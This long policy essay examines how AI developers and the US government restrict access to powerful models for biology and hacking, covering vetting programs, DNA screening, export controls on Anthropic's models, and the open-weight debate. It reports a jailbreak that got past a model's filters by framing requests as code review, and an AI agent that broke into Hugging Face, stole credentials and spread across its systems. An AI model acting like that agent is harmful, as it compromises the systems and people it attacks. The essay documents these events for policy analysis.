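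OpenAI checks the applicant's institution as well as the person. For its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that matches the institution's mission. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* adds a government ID check and asks for evidence of public benefit, good governance and secure systems.

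The terms for general models also address misuse by insiders. They cover ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate and a named person who watches for insider threats. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. Identity checks do little to stop misuse by trained employees with legitimate access to a laboratory, so OpenAI relies on employers to watch for it.

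According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company's models may give approved institutions more detail on dual-use topics but still refuse requests associated with weapons.

OpenAI's biology programs don't accept people working alone, though individuals can join the lower tier of its security program. A university lab has to apply through its head, and its approval doesn't cover colleagues who share the university's email domain. Labs outside the United States can't use the academic plan, so a careful scientist at a small institute abroad may be limited to the public models.

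### Why a head start is worth less in biology

Releasing a model to defenders first works fairly well for a company like Mozilla, which can write a patch for Firefox, test it and send copies to every user at almost no cost. Someone who wants to protect people against a disease has to go through slower steps:

1. **Choose a target.** Glasswing's partners scanned existing code and got a list of particular flaws. Vaccine developers have no such list for a disease that nobody has made yet, so they have to guess what to prepare for.
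2. **Design a vaccine or drug.** AI can probably save the most time here. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind as most valuable for early discovery and for coming up with hypotheses.
3. **Run trials.** Doctors have to give the product to people and wait to see whether it is safe and works. A faster model doesn't shorten the wait much. As of April 2026, no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval.
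4. **Manufacture it.** A second copy of a patch is free, but a factory has to make every dose.
5. **Deliver it.** Health workers have to reach people one by one, and some will refuse. Hospitals are slow to install patches too, so the gap between the two fields is smaller at this step.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorized it that December. Better design tools could have saved only days of those eleven months. A head start of four to seven months, like the one Glasswing's members got, would have run out during the trials. Software makers still benefit from the flaws they fix before a head start ends, but a partly tested vaccine doesn't yet protect the public.

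Early access to biological AI capabilities still helps defenders with work that resembles software, such as outbreak modeling, because a health agency could put a better model to use within weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that AI should "meaningfully advantage" those who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for tracking outbreaks, modeling how diseases spread, and developing vaccines, treatments and measures that don't depend on drugs.

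For vaccines, restrictions would have to last for years to give defenders the same benefit that a few months can give a software company. The lag of open-weight models was measured on hacking tests, and the lag in biology may be different. But if it is similar, AI developers can't rely on restrictions to keep the capability scarce until treatments are ready.

### Institutions that can vouch for researchers

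Checking applicants may be easier in biology than in cybersecurity. Most professional biologists need a laboratory, usually run by a university, hospital or company that has hired them, knows roughly what the laboratory is doing and can answer an AI developer's questions. A freelance bug hunter can do excellent work with a laptop and no employer, so a reviewer has little to examine.

An institution's approval of a person doesn't show that each of their projects is safe. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help write a grant proposal for altering a mosquito-borne virus to make it more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but Anthropic blocked the request because others could misuse the results. Grant proposals are usually part of an ordinary scientific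 job, so this researcher might well have passed a check of identity and employer.

### Screening DNA orders

Carrying out a harmful biological plan also requires physical materials, and suppliers can check who is buying them. Scientists can order custom DNA sequences online and receive the DNA by mail. Many of the companies that make it check who the customer is and compare the order with sequences they consider dangerous. These checks resemble AI developers' identity checks and safety classifiers, but they work whether the customer got the idea from Mythos, a downloaded model or a textbook.

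Biological materials can be checked when they are shipped, but a software exploit is only text and has no such checkpoint. This difference is the best reason to think restricting AI for biology can still accomplish something after open-weight models catch up.

In the United States, this screening was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy that makes it a condition for research with federal life-science funding. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers on a public government list. To get on the list, suppliers must:

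- check their customers' identities
- have orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) screened
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test the screeners against them.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 2027. The policy isn't an act of Congress. It binds researchers who take federal money, but a company that pays for its own research can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wants Congress to extend the requirement to everyone. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.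 What about everyone else?*, such a law has already been drafted.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a US rule might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without any treaty, so that they can keep selling to American buyers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins also notes that companies in the industry support making screening a legal requirement. That is plausible, since without a requirement a firm that pays for screening loses business to one that doesn't.

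Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticized the 50-nucleotide threshold and some vague wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that making DNA from scratch is only one way to alter an organism. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

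Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting that goal could still leave up to a fifth of suppliers not doing both. Sentinel also wants 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Another goal is to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. The government's public list may make that harder, since anyone will be able to see which suppliers are missing from it.

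In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update on Sentinel Bio's plans, Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents and new laboratory methods may make many current screening procedures inadequate. But screening programs are software, and their makers can fix them quickly and send the fix to every supplier, so giving those makers early access to a new model could be one of the more useful head starts in biology. Sentinel Bio is also starting work on further checkpoints, including suppliers of live pathogens and contract laboratories that run experiments for clients.

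### Managed access to biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will fold or design a new one. They can be small enough for a university lab to build and run, and scientists often publish them for anyone to download. The filters on Claude and ChatGPT don't affect them.

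NTI and other groups have proposed managed access for these tools. A developer would share a riskier tool only with users it has checked, or let them use it through a server, and would leave low-risk tools open. AI companies already do something similar, but a university lab has no staff to examine passports and answer appeals. Checks by a shared service, or by the universities that already vouch for their researchers, would probably be more realistic. Server-only access would also be a drawback for researchers, who often want to download a tool to inspect it or retrain it on their own data.

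Managed access remains a proposal, whereas the DNA policy already has set dates. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the governance of biological tools, the governance of biological data and the screening of DNA orders as separate parts of prevention. Of these, controls on data would come earliest. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter limits on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. Such limits could affect future tools, but neither they nor managed access can recall tools that people have already downloaded.

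## Government decisions about who may have access

Until June 2026, the US government mostly let AI developers choose their own customers. That month it overruled Anthropic, and the public could not use Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. Officials have since helped decide who gets access to the strongest models, under rules that are partly secret and nominally voluntary.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

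Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order giving officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of such models, so the review didn't exist yet. The government had nevertheless told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told another outlet that the company had told officials the release date several times and that they hadn't objected.

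Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's filters and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

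Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sources on Anthropic's side said the first call came at 1 p.m., with a demand to take both models down within 90 minutes but no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

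Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday, 16 June, with the controls still in place. Lutnick first eased them on 26 June by dropping the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

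On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Only the approved US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 at first. Although the legal requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### The jailbreak dispute

The government's fear is understandable, because Fable is Mythos behind filters, and a way past the filters could give anyone on the internet the model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the argument for giving defenders a head start, applied to the government itself.

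Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* in Tom's Hardware. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had not refused to fix anything.

Anthropic replied that the finding was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic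 tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, but is a more independent judge of it than either party.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this finding, but other evidence better supported the government's broader worry. The UK's AI Security Institute had already got several steps of a longer attack out of Fable, which is closer to what officials feared than anything in Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main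 reason for it.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set, which is at least a reason to treat Anthropic differently.

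Anthropic's stronger complaint was about the standard for recalling a model. Many security experts agree with the company that no developer can rule out jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, officials could recall any model they chose. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

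### Export law applied to a chatbot

Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them for items with both civilian and military uses. It can publish a rule for everyone or send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and in private. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the example of letters that BIS sent to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Such letters usually concern particular customers or countries, but the one Anthropic received covered every foreigner in the world.

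It covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as having exported it to that person's home country. Giving such technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to Canada.

The order depended on treating the model as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter names no such item. Earlier US controls on AI, which the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered a model's weights, not the model itself.

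Commerce also had to treat using the model as receiving it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply Commerce could make, that access may amount to a transfer because distillation lets a rival rebuild part of a model from its answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The distillation argument seems stronger than this response allows when applied to a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, but it has almost no force when applied to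 one Canadian programmer.

To justify acting, Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with these hacking abilities could plausibly interest such users, but finds no precedent for extending the rule to everyone abroad.

Lawyers disagree about how weak the legal basis for the order is. Lawfare called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order canceled. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have ended the best chance of a court ruling. If so, another developer that receives such a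 letter would face the same uncertainty.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the procedure in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked what would get the order lifted and whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard.

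According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter that shut out all foreign customers, and that such letters don't need their review. An ordinary license application, even for a single foreign customer, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler also denied that the decision was based on a phone call, and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

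### Nationality as a condition of access

A rule based on nationality is hard to apply online. Anthropic checked the IDs of only some users, and many IDs would not have been enough, since a US driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship. Export law also treats permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status.

The problem is worse when software sends the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls could also cover companies' internal tools and automated agents that pass work to a restricted model. If a US hospital's scheduling program calls Fable in the background, the hospital may be exporting technology every time a nurse on a work visa uses the program. To comply, it would have to find out which of its programs call which models and which of its staff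 are foreign. The law firm suggests that companies do this and record when they cut off access.

Nationality is also a poor guide to what a person will do with a model, since an American thief would get access under this test and a Canadian defender would not. It is a better guide to foreign intelligence services, which were the government's concern, but they could get around the rule by renting an account from a reseller or stealing one from a US company. The UK's AI Security Institute was still testing Fable's filters when the model came out. Its staff are mostly foreigners under US law, so the order presumably stopped them as well.

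Lutnick's letter of 26 June largely dropped nationality as a criterion for access. It allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Access now depended on a person's employer, which is close to how Anthropic and OpenAI were already vetting their customers.

### What Anthropic promised

When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it made four commitments to the government:

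- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government bodies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
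- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these is about nationality, although the order was about foreigners. The only technical change Anthropic described was the new filter against the technique in Amazon's report. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals. There may have been a private arrangement, or the government may have mainly wanted Anthropic to consult it before the next release.

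Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

Anthropic's proposal didn't say how to combine the four scores, and Amazon's finding shows why the weighting would matter. The finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, and probably low on the second. But it could score fairly high on the other two, because asking a model to fix flaws takes no skill and anyone might think of it. A shared scale might have helped the two sides see what they disagreed about, but officials could still have reached the same decision.

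### The June executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

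A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even a 30-day wait might use up a seventh to a quarter of a head start like Glasswing's. Less would be lost if the government's tests ran alongside the developer's own.

Other parts of the order could help organizations that the companies' programs serve poorly. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse might reduce the duplicate reports that have taken up maintainers' time.

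The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, and ten days after the order, Commerce required a license under a different law. An administration official also told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which sounds a lot like preclearance.

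Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicted that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary system. Kessler's testimony in July supports this. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's path, a threat that makes cooperation voluntary only in a narrow sense.

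Outsiders can't judge the review because they haven't seen it. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. It's harder to see why the steps a company must follow, or its right to object, should be secret.

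At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge, on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reads it as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation. The June letter therefore remains the clearest example of what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

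### Customer lists that officials approve

The government had begun reviewing Anthropic's customers before the June order. In the spring, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that it wanted to give access to Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Herrera and Nolan report that the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The two groups together probably make up most of the expansion that Anthropic announced on 2 June.

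One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. The longer list and the Korean firm's inclusion reportedly damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before Fable's release.

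This case shows both a benefit and a problem of government involvement in vetting. An intelligence agency may know things about a company's owners or suppliers that Anthropic could never find in a business registry. But the company may have no way to respond to officials' suspicions if they keep the evidence secret, and a mistaken suspicion would shut out a defender whose network serves a large part of a country.

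OpenAI accepted government involvement without an order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced GPT-5.6 and limited the first release to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Wingrove and Metz (2026) write in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved these partners. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Informing officials leaves the choice with the company, but two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown OpenAI would hardly have kept a partner that officials opposed.

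OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and said it expected to release the model more widely within weeks. It also said government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. By August, ordinary customers were using a GPT-5.6 model with the usual safeguards.

The arrangement has lasted longest in Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's security program, where Anthropic and the US government have reviewed applicants together since October. This is close to the executive order's proposal that officials and a developer jointly choose trusted partners. The arrangement is easier to defend here than for GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, because few organizations need this tier and a mistake could endanger the public. A foreign electric utility might still reasonably wonder whether US officials would judge it by its security or by its government's relations with Washington.

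### Responses from other countries

Foreign governments and companies had been asking for access to Mythos since April, when Anthropic first described what it could do. They wanted to check their own software before attackers did. Anthropic had started with mostly American organizations, so many foreign defenders were still waiting when the June order arrived.

The order made their position worse overnight, and it applied equally to allies and adversaries. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order came as the G7, a group of large advanced economies, was meeting. On 17 June Amodei sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a summit discussion in Évian-les-Bains, with Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman across the table. Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. Anthropic's head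 of international business told reporters in Seoul the next day that the models would be back within days. The first approvals came eight days later and were for organizations in the United States.

An excluded defender abroad could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or an open-weight model, and both could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Most of Fable's users were writing, programming or analyzing data, so the loss of access mostly affected work unrelated to hacking. Foreign businesses that had built products on Fable learned that an official in Washington could cut off their access in an evening.

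Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that such limits would leave the United States behind, because criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something. His argument holds for criminals who can get a similar model elsewhere, but it was weaker for Mythos-level hacking in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out. A stronger argument is that foreign banks and ministries choosing an AI supplier now have to count the US government's decisions among the risks, and a Chinese open-weight model doesn't carry that risk once downloaded.

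### Identity checks by cloud providers

The June order asked Anthropic to separate US from foreign users, something the US government had earlier tried to require of cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft. They would have had to:

- work out which customers were foreign and verify their identities
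- make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same
- tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks

The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers to hide. The reports on AI training came from an order President Biden signed in 2023.

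Commerce had not finalized the proposal when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks came under a separate order that Trump himself had issued in 2021. Lawmakers have since focused instead on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, which also weakens the legal case for the Anthropic letter.

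The 2024 proposal would probably not have solved Anthropic's problem, because it covered services on which customers run software of their own choosing, and Claude's users don't do that. It could matter more for open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive computers that many people rent, so a cloud provider that knows its customers could check some users whom no AI developer can, much as DNA suppliers check their buyers.

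Resellers and front companies could get around these checks too. Someone could also rent a server from a provider outside the United States that has no American parent or supplier. The checks would work best against attackers who need a lot of computing power for a long time, because they leave more records and have fewer providers to choose from. A criminal who needs one exploit could finish before anyone reviewed the account.

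## Restricted access and the promise of AI for everyone

The companies that run these checks have also promised AI to everyone. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most things, benefits all of humanity. Its chief executive went further in April, writing in *Our principles* that OpenAI wanted to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" (Altman, 2026). Altman also promised to resist AI concentrating power in a few hands, and wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, so that they were "not just made by AI labs".

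Altman said OpenAI would err on the side of caution when it was unsure and relax constraints as evidence came in. He could imagine periods when it had to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". One such period had arguably already begun, since OpenAI had been vetting security workers for nearly three months by then.

OpenAI was more specific about that vetting in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), where it promised to make its tools as widely available as it could without enabling misuse, to use "clear, objective criteria", and to automate the decisions over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

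Meta has promised the most. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company wanted to bring superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, to everyone, but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued against limiting what individuals can do with AI in security and science, and wrote that people should face restrictions only "when truly required".

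### Four meanings of "everyone"

These promises could mean that everyone gets the same model, that everyone gets the same capabilities, that everyone has a fair chance to qualify for them, or that everyone shares in the benefits. A developer can keep a promise in one of these senses while breaking it in another.

Anthropic comes close to giving everyone the same model, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. OpenAI doesn't, since it reserves GPT-6 Cyber for customers it has approved. But shared weights matter little to a freelancer who wants an exploit, because Fable and Mythos have different filters and Fable's block the request. Open-weight models come closest to giving everyone the same model, though only people who can afford the computers can run them.

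Access programs are designed to withhold some capabilities from the public, so none of them gives everyone the same AI. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Red have a model that carries out nearly all the advanced hacking requests that the public model refuses. Outside the blocked subjects, the difference is small, so the programs hardly affect the promise of AI for everyone. But they break it almost completely for people who work in those subjects and don't have access.

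OpenAI's talk of objective criteria implies a fair chance to qualify. For the chance to be fair, the conditions should relate to the risk, applicants should be able to find out what they are, and an honest person should be able to meet them. The lower tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic do reasonably well by this standard. Individuals can apply, and the main requirements are a paid plan, an ID check and, at OpenAI, a hardware key. The upper tiers do worse because skilled freelancers can't reach them, apart from a few exceptions at OpenAI. People in countries the companies don't serve can't qualify for any tier.

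The fourth meaning is the one in OpenAI's mission statement, where the company promises that AI will benefit humanity but doesn't specify who will operate it. People who have never heard of Mythos still get the patches that Mozilla wrote with its help. This promise is the easiest to keep when access is restricted, but it depends on people writing and installing the patches, and most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects are still unpatched. Sharing the benefits also doesn't give the public a say in the rules, which Altman had promised separately.

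### Zuckerberg's case for equal capabilities

Zuckerberg argues that the second meaning is both the safest and the fairest. A superintelligent lawyer would let one person win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. One person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the skill, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses. Police and armies would stay ahead of criminals because they have more computing power and can get more out of the same model. On this view, restrictions tend to concentrate power in a few institutions that nobody can check.

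The comparison with lawyers leaves out timing. Both sides in a lawsuit appear before the same judge on the same day, but an attacker can exploit a flaw faster than a hospital and its supplier can fix it. Zuckerberg expects the advantage to pass "definitively" to defenders once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That may be right, but hospitals have to defend themselves in the years before it happens.

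Zuckerberg also argues that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can look for their flaws. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg had been in public code for 16 years. One bug doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows that a flaw can go unnoticed even when many people are free to look for it.

Zuckerberg accepts a version of defender-first release for the near term. Meta proposes that developers give the government copies of new models while they are still in training, along with engineers to help, so that officials can repair critical systems. Zuckerberg also allows that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". His disagreement with OpenAI and Anthropic is narrower than it first appears, because all three would give some defenders a head start. Zuckerberg would give it to the government during training,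 so that the public hardly has to wait.

Meta has commercial reasons to prefer this. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a critic who agrees that shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting voting systems and benefits payments, but thinks only Meta will gain if everyone uses systems Meta designed. Meta's commitment is also limited, since Zuckerberg promised to release "some" open-source models soon but didn't specify their capabilities.

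### Choosing winners in the security industry

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June Axios argued that they now also compete on access to models, which makes OpenAI and Anthropic the industry's "kingmakers". Organizations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The first list of participants that OpenAI published, in April, gives this criticism some support. Of its 17 names, eight are banks or other large financial firms, and most of the rest sell security products or internet infrastructure. OpenAI intended this. Its action plan from the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), promised to give priority to firms whose work protects thousands or millions of others, starting with the financial sector. That is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, but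 it also means that CrowdStrike could improve its products with GPT-5.4-Cyber while a new competitor was still applying for access.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* probably has a similar effect. It puts OpenAI's models into products and services that defenders "already trust", and startups, being new, have few of those. So a hospital that wants an AI-assisted security product is likely to buy it from a company it already knows.

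It is still unclear whether restricted access has changed which companies win in the market. In June Axios was watching whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match. The advantage may not last. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September. A firm that one developer refuses can apply to another with different rules, so a contractor serving police forces, whom Anthropic treats with caution, may do better at OpenAI, whose members include law-enforcement organizations. Since August, a firm that both have refused can build on GLM-5.3. But a few months of exclusive access could be enough to win customers on long contracts, who would still be committed when access becomes common.

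#### Commercial motives on both sides

Selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while selling them to everyone else, which Axios called "the best of both worlds" for companies that were considering going public. The Decoder pointed out that in his principles, Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and leaves out a market with many competing AI providers. OpenAI can then describe itself as spreading power while remaining the company everyone has to go through.

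Their opponents have commercial interests too. In July a group of companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants defenders everywhere to have strong open models that they control. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists the members, and NVIDIA sells the chips that people would need to run such models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a victory for open models would make AI more like a commodity and could squeeze the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic just before they go public.

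Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA were on OpenAI's April list of trusted participants and also joined the alliance. They presumably value early access to the restricted models but don't want to depend on it.

Nearly everyone in the dispute would profit if their own side won, so motives can't settle it. A developer that restricts a capability for profit may choose the same customers as one that restricts it out of caution. But the cautious developer should be more willing to publish its evidence and let outsiders review its refusals, because it has less to lose by doing so.

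### Defenders left outside

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several of the company's systems over a weekend. To find out what it had done, the security team had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions. The team first tried the strongest hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they were full of real attack commands.

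The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished a job in hours that would normally have taken days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes "the asymmetry problem," in which usage rules stopped the defenders while the attacker followed none. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that OpenAI had admitted that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, drove the attack. Only a developer and its chosen testers can run an unreleased model, so no check on ordinary customers would have prevented this attack.

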